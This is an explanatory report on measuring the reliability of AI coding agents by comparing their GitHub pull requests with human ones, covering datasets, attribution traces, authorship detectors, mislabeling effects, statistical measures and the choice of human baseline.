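# Judging the reliability of AI coding agents by comparing their pull requests with human ones

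## Pull requests, coding agents and what reliability means

A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that a project's maintainers, the people with authority to merge changes, can discuss, revise, merge or close. Programmers have long used pull requests to contribute to open-source projects on GitHub, the most common site for hosting code, and AI coding agents now open them too. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that between 15 and 20% of GitHub projects showed traces of such agents by October 2025. Agents and people leave the same kinds of record, often in the same projects, and researchers compare those records to judge how reliable the agents' code is.

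### From a task to a merged change

*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs one small change in the repository githubnext/gh-aw that took a typical course. The change began as an issue, a written request on the project's page. A developer assigned the issue to GitHub Copilot's agent, which opened a pull request and worked for about 17 minutes, through 45 rounds of reasoning and tool use. A developer then commented asking for an addition to a test prompt, and the agent spent nearly ten more minutes on it. Further comments on particular lines of code led to a third session of about the same length. The pull request was merged a little over six hours after it was opened.

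Each stage leaves a record. The issue records the task as someone first worded it. Commits record the work as saved batches of edits, each with a message, an author and a time. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, a pull request has one tab for the description, timeline, comments and reviews, another for the results of automated tests and builds, and another for the diff, meaning the lines that the change adds and deletes. Some projects also set conditions for merging. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists as common conditions an approving review from another collaborator and a pass on all required checks. The timeline shows which account merged the change and when, but not always who decided to merge it. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) points out that when an automated account carries out the merge, the log does not record who made the decision.

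After the merge, the evidence comes from the project's history rather than the pull request. Later commits may edit, repair or reverse the merged lines, and people may open new issues about faults in them.

### What a coding agent is

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out a programming task, which can include opening a pull request. In the loop that Robbes and colleagues describe, a surrounding program called the harness sends the model the task description and a list of tools, such as file search, an editor or a command shell. If the model's response contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, in some setups only after asking the user for permission. The harness then adds the result to the text so far and queries the model again, repeating this until a response marks the task as finished. Compiler errors and failed tests also go back into the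 loop, so an agent can correct much of its code before anyone else sees it.

Code-completion tools have no such loop. The editor gathers the context, and the model suggests the next lines for a programmer to accept or ignore. Automation bots, such as programs that propose updates to outdated software libraries, do open pull requests, but they follow fixed rules and use no language model.

Developers differ in how much of the work they keep. Some approve each tool call and steer the agent prompt by prompt. Others assign an issue and wait for the pull request, which is how Copilot's agent works. Devin, Cognition's agent, can explore a codebase and pick up tasks through Slack, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

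Chung and Hassan tried to measure this in 29,585 closed pull requests by checking who made the first commit. An agent made it at least 96% of the time for Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while a person made it at least 95% of the time for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Part of that difference may come only from whose account the tools use. Copilot and Devin have bot accounts, but Codex and Claude Code work under their user's own GitHub account, as Russo (2026) notes in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*. A firmer finding is that people kept nearly all the authority to merge, whichever tool had done the work.

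People also shape the code, so a merged agent pull request is often the joint work of an agent and the people working with it. Sohail and colleagues followed 7,581 Copilot pull requests, and in 58% of them no developer asked the agent for more work. Projects merged 62% of these, compared with 78% of the ones where a developer did ask. The guidance may have improved the code, or developers may have commented mainly on changes that were already promising.

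### Four questions about reliability

Reliability here means how consistently an agent's changes do what they claim, break nothing else and keep working after merge. Different records help answer each of the four questions in this definition.

Evidence of whether a change does what it claims comes from the issue, the description, the diff, any tests written for the change and the reviewers' comments. Agreement between the description and the diff is easy to measure but weak proof, because a description can closely match an edit that doesn't work. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) scored this agreement with CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, and reported averages of 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people.

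*Does it break anything else?* Before the merge, the main evidence comes from the project's existing tests, which run automatically on the pull request. They catch damage only in the behaviour they cover, so bug reports and reversals after the merge are also evidence.

Only a project's later history can show whether merged code lasts. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looks for follow-up fixes to merged agent pull requests and compares their frequency with a human baseline. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) instead tracks what happens to merged lines over time. An edited line is not necessarily faulty, since developers also extend and tidy code that works.

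An average hides how much results vary between tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering the idea that a system should behave consistently as well as succeed often, and gives a formula for consistency. Each task is run several times, and *p* is the share of its runs that succeed. The consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed half the time can have very different scores. If the first solves the same half of its tasks on every run, *p* is always 1 or 0 and the score is 1. If the second has an even chance on every task, *p* is 0.5 throughout and the score is 0. A maintainer could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but would have to check everything from the second.

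Public projects rarely include repeated runs of the same task, so their pull requests mostly show how results vary between kinds of work and between projects, and that variation can be wide. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) reports that, in a 2025 sample from popular repositories, maintainers merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes but only 65.3% of its pull requests overall.

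### Why people are the baseline

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for this kind of work, gives agents tasks built from GitHub issues and counts a task as solved when hidden tests pass, even if a maintainer would have rejected the code. Li and colleagues noted that the top systems in mid-2025 solved more than 70% of the tasks in a human-checked version. It is hard to tell what that score means for a project, because there is no record of how ordinary contributors perform under the same conditions.

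Codex's merge rate of 65.3% has the same defect when it stands alone. Li and colleagues compared it with the rate for human pull requests from the same group of popular repositories, which was 76.8%. (Both rates include pull requests still open in the total.) Codex was about 35 percentage points below a perfect record and 11.5 below the human rate. The human rate also reflects many factors unrelated to code quality, such as slow reviewers, changed plans and duplicate work, which affect agents too.

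The argument is strongest when both groups of pull requests come from the same project and face the same maintainers, tests and rules. Russo found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests took to close lay between repositories, even after he accounted for the change, the agent and the visible traits of the repository. Repositories also differed more in how they handled agents than in how they handled people. Pooling many projects can therefore make a difference between projects look like a difference between agents and humans.

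Projects can treat agent and human pull requests differently even when the same rules apply to both. Russo found that projects merged agent pull requests within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, about three times as often as human ones. Pull requests labeled human may also include agent work, because researchers apply that label when they find no trace of an agent, and some developers use agents without leaving one.

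### The AIDev dataset

Much of the published evidence comes from studies of a single collection of pull requests, AIDev, which Li, Zhang and Hassan built at Queen's University in Canada. They searched GitHub for marks that agents leave, such as a bot account's name or a standard branch-name prefix. The first two releases covered Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and a later one added Google's Jules. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the second release, which most of these studies use.

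| Data up to | All agent pull requests | Popular repositories only | Codex's share of the popular subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 456,535 | 7,122 in 856 repositories | 38% |
| August 2025 | 932,791 | 33,596 in 2,807 repositories | 65% |
| November 2025 | 2.7 million | 71,677 in 6,673 repositories | 50% |

In the first release, "popular" repositories were those with more than 500 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. In the later releases, the threshold was about 100. Researchers mostly work with the popular subset because it is the only part of the later releases that includes comments, reviews, commits and diffs.

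Codex makes up so much of the data that including it can reverse a result. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, compared pull requests with and without a commit line crediting a co-author. Projects merged 55.6% of those with the line and 77.5% of those without it. But Codex, which had by far the highest merge rate, almost never adds the line. With Codex excluded, the merge rate was 23.7 percentage points higher for pull requests with the line.

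AIDev's human sample is small. The second release has only 6,618 human pull requests and doesn't include their commits, so Ogenrwot and Businge had to fetch those from GitHub. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of how agents pair code with tests and other checks, assembled a new set of human pull requests on the grounds that AIDev offered no comparable one.

The age of the data is a more general problem. In the sample that Chung and Hassan used, 94% of the pull requests date from April to September 2025. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* appeared in November 2026 and still starts from the second release. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that the projects in that release are early adopters, since they had taken up agents before August 2025. The data also covers agents at different stages. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) counts 32 weeks of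 activity for Devin and 13 for Cursor. There are still few newer samples, though the one in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) runs to September 2026.

Agents have changed a great deal since mid-2025. Robbes and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task a model can complete alone doubles about every seven months, which would make it about five times longer by December 2026. The strongest agents now often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Their reliability may not have grown as much. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose faster. Merge rates and defect counts from 2025 may therefore not hold for current agents, which could well do better or, on harder tasks, worse.

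### Three ways to state a difference

Studies report gaps between agents and people in three main ways. The simplest is the *percentage-point difference*, one percentage minus another. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Projects accepted 83.8% of them and 91.0% of the human ones, a difference of 7.2 percentage points.

An *odds ratio* compares odds instead. The odds of acceptance are the share accepted divided by the share not accepted:

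- agent: 83.8 / 16.2 = 5.2
- human: 91.0 / 9.0 = 10.1
- odds ratio: 5.2 / 10.1 = 0.51

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here the agent's odds of acceptance are about half the human odds, which sounds far worse than a gap of 7.2 percentage points, though both describe the same data. Projects accepted agent pull requests at 92% of the human rate. Odds ratios are common because logistic regression, the usual method for adjusting a yes-or-no outcome for other factors, produces them. Results can still depend on the adjustment method. Yu and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.22 in favour of the co-author line after adjusting for agent, project and workflow, but a second method found no stable association.

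For quantities such as commits or lines of code, many studies use *Cliff's delta*. It compares every human pull request with every agent one, subtracts the number of pairs in which the human value is lower from the number in which it is higher, and divides by the total number of pairs. The result runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that neither group tends to have higher values. Suppose three human pull requests have 1, 3 and 4 commits, and three agent ones have 1, 1 and 2. Of the nine pairs, the human value is higher in six, lower in one and equal in two, so delta is (6 − 1) / 9, or 0.56. If the human pull request with 4 commits had 400 instead, the human average would rise from under 3 to about 135, but delta would stay at 0.56. This is useful because a few very large pull requests can distort an average. Ogenrwot and Businge report a delta of 0.54 for the number of commits, with humans making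 more, and 0.32 for total lines changed. They class the first as large and the second as small.

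## Finding out which pull requests agents wrote

These comparisons depend on correctly identifying which pull requests agents wrote. GitHub keeps no reliable record of whether a person or an agent wrote a change, so researchers rely on the traces that agents leave. Most traces are optional, and each agent leaves a different set.

An agent pull request is *disclosed* if the agent's own account opened it or if its description, labels or other metadata name the agent. It is *silent* if another account, usually a developer's, opened it and only its commits carry traces of an agent. The developer may not be hiding anything, since many tools work this way by default.

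### The traces that agents leave

In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of about three dozen agents. The table gives the approximate number of matches for five common ones, using the search of each kind that returned the most. A dash means they list no working search.

| Agent | Branch name | Label | Author or co-author of a commit | Configuration file or folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
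| Codex | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 305 | 3,300 |
| Copilot | 338,000 | – | 190,000 | 45,300 |
| Cursor | 209,000 | – | 206,000 | 98,300 |
| Devin | 49,800 | – | 14,800 | – |
| Claude Code | 20,700 | – | 2.7 million | 141,000 |

A bot account, such as Copilot's or Devin's, is the strongest evidence that an agent wrote a pull request. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) checked 184 commits matched by account, and every match was correct. But a search by account misses agents that work from their users' accounts, and pull requests that developers open themselves using an agent's commits. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied changes to the files that define cloud servers, networks and access rights. They found Copilot's work in 8,844 pull requests, of which developers had submitted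 3,786 (43%).

Branch names help with some of these cases. A branch is a separate line of work for preparing a change. Codex uses its user's account, but it starts its branch names with "codex/". The prefix is lost if the developer moves the work to a branch with another name. Tools that edit files on a developer's own computer often use whatever branch is already open, which may be why Claude Code has so few matches in that column.

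Labels, the tags that projects attach to pull requests, are useful mainly for identifying pull requests by Codex. The general label "ai-generated" had only about 1,900 matches across GitHub, and people with the right permissions can remove a label at any time.

Claude Code ends its commit messages with a co-author line by default, and some studies rely on that line alone. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) starts from 7.8 million commits with this line, then discards 1.6 million with no account name for the author. Most of those came from bots or from squash merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one.

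Users can switch the co-author line off. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace it with any text and that Cursor lets users and administrators disable it. Microsoft changed Visual Studio Code's default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases, so a jump in Copilot credits may reflect a new setting rather than more use. Robbes and colleagues also found instruction files that forbid the agent from ever signing commits. Disclosure therefore differs greatly between tools. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) reports explicit attribution in 80.5% of commits made with Claude and 8.6% of those made with Cursor, in a sample of 14,300 commits.

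Some tools add a footer such as "Generated with Claude Code", or a link to the session in which the agent did the work. Users can delete these too, and searches for them can easily miss commits or match unrelated ones. Khosravani and Mockus first searched their October 2025 data for "Generated by Replit", the footer of an app-building tool, and found four commits. When they added another line that Replit writes, they found 312,705. A broad search for "codex" also caught unrelated commits about repositories and data fields of that name.

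Configuration files, such as CLAUDE.md or Cursor's .cursorrules, show that someone prepared a project for an agent, but not who wrote any particular change. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude's files in 21,078 projects, and 63.6% of those also had commits signed by Claude in the same period. The rest may have used Claude without signatures or not at all. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with agent files keep all of them private by excluding them from the shared repository. AGENTS.md once indicated Codex, but it no longer identifies a specific agent because many agents now read it.

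### How much a single trace misses

Khosravani and Mockus measured how many of Claude Code's commits a search by bot account misses in World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories. They searched both by bot account and by commit message, counting co-author lines and footers. Together, the two searches found 850,157 commits in the October 2025 data. The bot account search alone found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%, which would have made Claude Code the fifth most active agent instead of the second. Even the larger figure is a minimum, because it leaves out commits with neither the bot account nor an identifying message.

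They then compared their commit counts with the pull requests in AIDev.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in World of Code |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The two records have few repositories in common. AIDev missed 79% of the repositories in which Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code's commits during the same months, and their commit search found only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories. Khosravani and Mockus say this is because Codex's changes usually arrive through squash merges that erase the agent's name from the project's history, while Claude Code often commits directly, without a pull request.

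The separation is probably less complete than it appears in the table. The zero for Cursor may come from searching for a name suffix that Cursor doesn't use. Robbes and colleagues found 206,000 matches for Cursor as an author or co-author. Claude Code's small number of pull requests is also out of date, because opening them became part of its workflow only in late September 2025.

The kind of work an agent seems to do also depends on whether we look at pull requests or commits. Devin appears often in both. New features make up 45% of its classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes make up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A comparison based on pull requests therefore covers one way of using an agent, and its results may not hold for code that developers commit directly.

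### Recognizing agents without signatures

If agents write differently from people, a detector might recognize an agent's work even without a signature. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects. They removed the signatures and tool names, trained detectors on some of the projects, and tested the detectors on others.

Their best detectors had an AUC of 0.859. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To label commits, however, a researcher has to pick a cutoff and flag everything above it. *Precision* is then the share of flagged commits that really are agents', and *recall* is the share of agents' commits that the detector flags. Agents had written 5.9% of the test commits, and at that share no detector had a precision above 0.332.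 The detector with that precision had a recall of 0.497. In a typical batch of 1,000 commits, it would produce these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Human commits | 59 | 882 | 941 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

Humans wrote about two in three of the flagged commits, even though the detector flags only 6% of human commits. Human commits outnumber agent ones by 16 to 1, so a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than correct flags. If agents wrote half the commits, about 89% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. A detector tested on a balanced sample can therefore look far better than it would be in a real project.

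The labels behind these figures are uncertain too. Horikawa and colleagues labelled a pull request "human" if they found no agent signature, so some of the 59 false alarms could be unsigned agent work. They describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI had only completed lines of code, and nothing in the commits could show who was right.

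The detectors relied mostly on commit messages. A detector given only the messages had the same AUC as one also given the code, while one given only the code reached 0.716. Long messages were the main sign that an agent wrote a commit, especially for Claude Code. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits only with human ones of similar size and message length, the best detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600. A user could remove much of the signal by asking the agent for short messages.

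Detectors also did badly on agents they had not seen in training. The detector in the table above had an AUC of 0.524 on Claude Code's commits when its training data left out Claude Code, barely better than guessing. A simpler detector based on features such as message length had an AUC of 0.702, but when its cutoff was set using data from the other agents, it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Results for Cursor, Devin and Jules were better, though based on far fewer commits.

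Performance also changed over time. One detector trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that the dip occurred because fewer Copilot commits temporarily used its standard message template. A researcher using the detector to count agent commits could have mistaken this change in messages for a fall in Copilot's use.

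Whole pull requests give a detector more text to work with. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) separated agent pull requests from human ones with an F1 score of 0.89, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The sample was balanced, so precision would again be lower where ag
pull requests are rare. The detector also distinguished agents it had not seen from familiar ones, with an AUC of 0.84, but this test did not compare unfamiliar agents with people.

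Ghaleb searched the text of the pull requests that AIDev labels human and found explicit signs of an agent, such as a co-author line or a session link, in 334 of them (5.0%). The detector, which had no access to those signs, tended to give these pull requests high scores. Of the pull requests labeled human that it rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's, 39% contained an explicit sign. Some of the others with high scores are probably agents' work too.

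Telling known agents apart is easier, and scores for it can be misleading. Ghaleb's earlier *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an F1 of 97.2% for identifying which of five agents opened a pull request. The test included no human pull requests, so this score doesn't measure how well the method separates agents from people. The classifier also recognized only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests. Explicit signs can inflate such scores. AIDev identifies Claude Code's pull requests by their co-author line, so a classifier that sees this line only rediscovers the label. In *AgenTag*, removing the signs lowered the F1 for Claude Code from 0.72 to 0.45.

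For now, detectors make too many mistakes to be used to label pull requests as human or agent-written. They can still help researchers choose which pull requests to inspect by hand, or check how many agent-written ones a supposedly human group contains.

### What mislabeling does to a measured gap

Suppose that projects merge human pull requests at rate *H* and disclosed agent ones at rate *A*. A share *e* of the group labeled human is really agents' work, and it fares just like the disclosed kind. The merge rate measured for the "human" group is then (1 − *e*)*H* + *eA*. Subtracting *A* gives:

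observed gap = (1 − *e*) × (*H* − *A*)

Mislabeling therefore makes agents and people look more alike than they are. Barrak and colleagues set aside pull requests from disclosed agents and automation bots, then found agent traces in the commits of 12.3% of the rest, which a study might take for human. With this realistic value for *e*, a true gap of 10 percentage points would show as 8.8. With the 5.0% that Ghaleb found in AIDev, it would show as 9.5. Cliff's delta and differences in averages shrink by the same factor, but odds ratios and differences in medians do not.

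A researcher who knew *e* could undo the error by dividing the observed gap by 1 − *e*. That works only if the hidden agent work fares like the disclosed work, and it may not. A developer who submits an agent's code personally may have checked it, edited it or thrown away worse attempts first. If *S* is the merge rate of the hidden work, the formula becomes:

observed gap = (*H* − *A*) − *e* × (*H* − *S*)

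When *S* is higher than *H*, mislabeling widens the gap instead of shrinking it. This would happen with the raw figures from Barrak and colleagues, in which projects merged 87.4% of silent agent pull requests, 78.9% of human ones and 76.3% of disclosed agent ones. The gap between human and disclosed agent pull requests is 2.6 points. Leaving the silent ones in the human group would raise the measured gap to 3.6 points, and dividing by 1 − *e* would raise it to 4.2, even further from the correct figure. It's safer to find as many silent pull requests as possible and report them separately.

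Even after a researcher moves the traceable cases out of the human group, nobody knows how much untraceable agent work is left in it. The researcher can recalculate the result for several plausible values of *e* and *S* to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Removing automation bots

Automation bots can distort the human group even more than hidden agents. Barrak and colleagues found that bots had opened 32.9% of the pull requests left after removing those by disclosed agents. Projects merged 51.8% of the bots' pull requests, mostly because a newer update often replaces an older one before anyone merges it. Counting the bots as human would lower the human merge rate from 78.9% to 69.2%, making disclosed agents, at 76.3%, seem to do better than people.

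An estimated 88% of bots' pull requests in this data upgraded tools or components to newer versions, compared with 8% of human ones. The typical bot change was also much smaller than the typical human one, so leaving bots in the human group would exaggerate how large agents' changes are by comparison.

Russo excluded accounts that GitHub classes as bots, accounts with usernames ending in "[bot]", accounts on a list of known automation accounts, and accounts whose names match an agent's. This can still miss a bot that runs under an ordinary username if nobody has put it on the list.

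Researchers have to search for agents before removing bots. Otherwise they would discard some of the disclosed agents, because Devin's and Jules's usernames also end in "[bot]". Bots can also submit an agent's work. Barrak and colleagues found 1,138 pull requests that bots had opened but whose commits carried agent traces, and counted them as silent agent pull requests.

### A labeling procedure

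The order that Barrak and colleagues followed also suits other kinds of code:

1. Collect each pull request with its opening account, branch name, labels, description and commits. Take the commits from the pull request rather than the project's main history, where a squash merge may have erased the agent's name. Exclude pull requests whose commits are no longer available.
2. Label a pull request as a disclosed agent's if an agent's account opened it or its metadata carries an agent's signature.
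3. Search every commit in the remaining pull requests for agent accounts, email addresses, co-author lines and footers. A single match makes it a silent agent pull request.
4. Among those with no agent trace, label the ones from automation accounts as bots'.
5. Label the rest human, and state that this means only that no agent trace turned up.

Applied to pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026, these steps gave four groups:

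| Group | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human (no agent trace) | 199,343 | 57.1% |
| Automation bot | 111,192 | 31.8% |
| Silent agent | 27,842 | 8.0% |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 3.1% |

Silent pull requests have outnumbered disclosed ones since November 2025, so a study that counts only disclosed ones now misses most traceable agent pull requests.

Researchers need to check the search rules by hand regularly. Khosravani and Mockus found that the accuracy of their message searches rose from 75.0% in the October 2025 data to 90.5% in the April 2026 data, partly because they had corrected the rules in between. A study should publish its rules with their dates, the number of matches checked, and the share that were correct. If a project has agent configuration files but no signed agent commits, its human group is more likely to contain hidden agent work, and researchers can test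 their results by repeating the analysis without that project.

Horikawa and colleagues recommend that maintainers require contributors to disclose agent use, for example with a line in each commit message that an automated check looks for before the merge. For maintainers who are assessing agents in their own project, this is a better option than searching for traces afterwards.

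## Choosing the human pull requests to compare with

After labeling the pull requests, a researcher has to decide which human ones to compare with the agents'. This choice can change the size of the gap between agents and humans, and even reverse it. Each option suits a different question, and most studies combine several options.

| Human pull requests | Question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| From all projects | Do agents do as well as people across GitHub? | Some projects merge far more readily than others |
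| From the same project | Do agents do as well as people here? | Few projects have enough of both |
| By the same submitter | Does this developer do as well with the agent as without it? | Matches are scarce |
| By newcomers | Is the agent as good as a newcomer? | An experienced developer may be guiding the agent |
| By core members | Could the agent stand in for a regular contributor? | Core members can often merge their own work |
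| Of the same task type and size | Does the agent do as well on similar work? | Task labels are rough, and size depends partly on the author |
| From before language models | Does the agent match people working without AI? | Coding practice has changed since |
| From the same months | Does the agent match what people submit now? | Some "human" work is unmarked agent work |

### All projects or the same project

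The study of infrastructure code by Barrak and colleagues shows how this choice can reverse a result. It covers 349,156 pull requests to 49,241 repositories. The table gives the agents' merge rate minus the human one, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw merge rates | +8.5 | −2.6 |
| Adjusted for size, tool and month | +6.2 | −4.2 |
| Adjusted for the same factors, within repositories | −4.0 | −10.4 |

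Silent agents do worse than people when compared within the same repositories. They seem to do better across all repositories because they work mostly in projects that merge readily. Repositories with silent agent pull requests merged 86.2% of their human ones, while other repositories merged 75.6%. The silent agents' own rate was 87.4%, so just leaving out the other repositories cuts their lead from 8.5 points to 1.2.

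A made-up example with two projects shows how a group can lead overall and trail everywhere:

| | Lenient project | Strict project | Both projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 819 of 900 (91%) | 66 of 100 (66%) | 885 of 1,000 (88.5%) |
| Human | 380 of 400 (95%) | 420 of 600 (70%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The agent trails the humans by 4 points in each project but leads by 8.5 points overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because 90% of the agent's pull requests go to the lenient project, compared with 40% of the human ones.

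Barrak and colleagues made the comparison within repositories with a regression, which estimates how the chance of a merge changes with one factor while the others stay the same. In slightly simplified form, their model is:

*merged* = *R* + *b*₁ × *silent* + *b*₂ × *disclosed* + *b*₃ × *bot* + *c*₁ × log(*lines*) + *c*₂ × log(*files*) + *M* + *T* + *error*

Here *merged* is 1 for a merged pull request and 0 for any other. The variables *silent*, *disclosed* and *bot* are also 1 or 0, and all three are 0 for a human pull request. *M* and *T* are constants for the month and the infrastructure tool. *R* is a separate constant for each repository, called a *repository fixed effect*. It accounts for whatever makes that repository merge more or less often, such as lenient maintainers. The coefficient *b*₁ is therefore the difference in merge rate between silent agent and human pull requests in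 the same repository. Its estimate is −0.040, or −4.0 percentage points. Without *R*, the same model gives +6.2 points. On the made-up data, a model with fixed effects would give −4.

A repository with only agent pull requests, or only human ones, adds nothing directly to this difference. Among the rest, those with many of both count most. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of agent and no other factors, a repository with *a* agent and *h* human pull requests has a weight of *ah* / (*a* + *h*). The weight is 25 for a repository with 50 of each, but only 0.99 for one with 99 agent pull requests and one human one. The −4.0 therefore describes mixed projects, and is little evidence about projects where agents open almost all the pull requests.

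Very active repositories can also dominate the comparison. The busiest 1% held between 19% and 36% of each group's pull requests, so Barrak and colleagues ran a second analysis with at most 50 pull requests per repository in each group. They also removed forks and projects that only demonstrate a tool. Both kinds of agent still trailed people, but the gap shrank to −2.1 points for silent agents, about half its earlier size, and to −8.4 points for disclosed ones.

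The gap within projects can be much wider for a particular agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make software faster, compares agent and human pull requests in five repositories where Devin wrote almost all the agent ones. These projects merged 41% of the agent pull requests and 80% of the human ones. The agents' merge rate was lower in all five, by 16 to 58 percentage points.

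The repository also matters more for agents than for people. Russo estimated that differences between repositories account for 27% of the variation in whether agent pull requests are rejected, compared with 13% for human ones. But comparing within projects reduces the amount of usable data. Russo started with 404 repositories that had at least ten agent pull requests and could use only 280 of them, mostly because the others had too few human pull requests to compare.

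### Newcomers, core members and the same developer

Even within one project, the people who start agents can differ from those who write pull requests themselves. Russo could identify who had started the agent for 80% of agent pull requests. Owners or members of the repository had started the agent for 43.8% of all agent pull requests, but had written only 27.8% of the human ones. So an agent's record may partly reflect the standing and experience of the people who use it.

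Comparing an agent with newcomers makes sense if a maintainer wants to know whether to welcome its pull requests as they would a stranger's. The comparison is fair only if the agent also works without help from someone who knows the project. Comparing it with core members is a harder test, and suits a project that wants to hand over regular work. But core members can often merge their own changes, which complicates the comparison. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects merged 61% of the human pull requests that nobody else had formally approved, and the author did the merging in 88% of those cases. Projects merged 12% of the agent pull requests that lacked such approval. In the crewAI project, the same code deletion was merged when a person submitted it but stalled when a bot account did.

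The user's standing seems to matter less for whether an agent's work gets merged. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) divided 1,701 agent users into core and peripheral developers by how many of their project's pull requests they had written or reviewed. Projects merged 72.8% of agent pull requests from core developers and 72.3% from peripheral developers. However, 85.8% of the core developers' merged changes went into the project's main branch, compared with 77.8% for peripheral developers. The rest went into side branches, where a mistake is less likely to reach users. Core developers were also less likely to merge an agent's change without running any automated checks (11.2% against 19.1%). A study that counts every merge equally would miss both differences.

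Comparing each developer's agent pull requests with their own human ones removes differences in skill and merging rights. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* did this, but had to drop 176 of 743 agent pull requests because they had no human match. Developers may still give the two groups different amounts of attention. Li and colleagues describe a developer who submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 without an agent over three years. That developer is unlikely to have checked each agent change as carefully as the earlier ones.

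### Task type and size

Some kinds of change are easier to get merged than others, so overall merge rates depend on what each group works on. In Li and colleagues' 2025 data, documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests but 7.8% of human ones. Codex's merge rate for documentation was 88.6%, compared with 76.5% for humans, but its overall rate was lower, at 65.3% compared with 76.8%.

These figures imply that Codex's merge rate for everything except documentation was (65.3 − 0.213 × 88.6) / 0.787, or about 59%. The same calculation gives about 77% for people. Codex therefore led by 12 points on documentation and trailed by 18 on other work. If documentation had made up 7.8% of Codex's pull requests, as it did of people's, Codex's overall rate would have been about 61%, and the gap would have been 15.5 points instead of 11.5.

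The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, give merge rates for each agent and task in AIDev's second release. For Copilot and Devin, they work out as follows:

| Task | Share of Copilot's work | Copilot merged | Share of Devin's work | Devin merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 33.5% | 38% | 39.5% | 54% |
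| Fixes | 40.2% | 42% | 25.9% | 43% |
| Documentation | 9.2% | 61% | 12.9% | 71% |
| Everything else | 17.0% | 45% | 21.7% | 55% |
| Total | 100% | 43% | 100% | 54% |

Devin leads Copilot by almost 11 points overall, but the two are nearly equal on fixes, which make up a much larger share of Copilot's work than of Devin's. If Devin had the same mix of tasks as Copilot, its total would fall to about 51% and its lead to about 8 points, so task mix accounts for roughly a fifth of the original difference.

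Adjusting for the task does not always change the result. Barrak and colleagues sorted infrastructure changes into types, such as creating new infrastructure, extending it or upgrading a component. New infrastructure made up 34.0% of disclosed agents' changes and 21.4% of people's. Yet adjusting for the type of change left the gaps within repositories at −2.1 points for silent agents and −8.4 for disclosed ones.

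Comparing each type separately was more informative. Silent agents trailed people by 11.6 points on upgrades but by less than one point on creating, extending or modifying infrastructure. Disclosed agents trailed by between 6 and 12 points on almost every type. The silent agents' gap on upgrades may not mean that maintainers disliked their work. Barrak and colleagues examined ten of these agents' unmerged upgrades and found that automation had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three.

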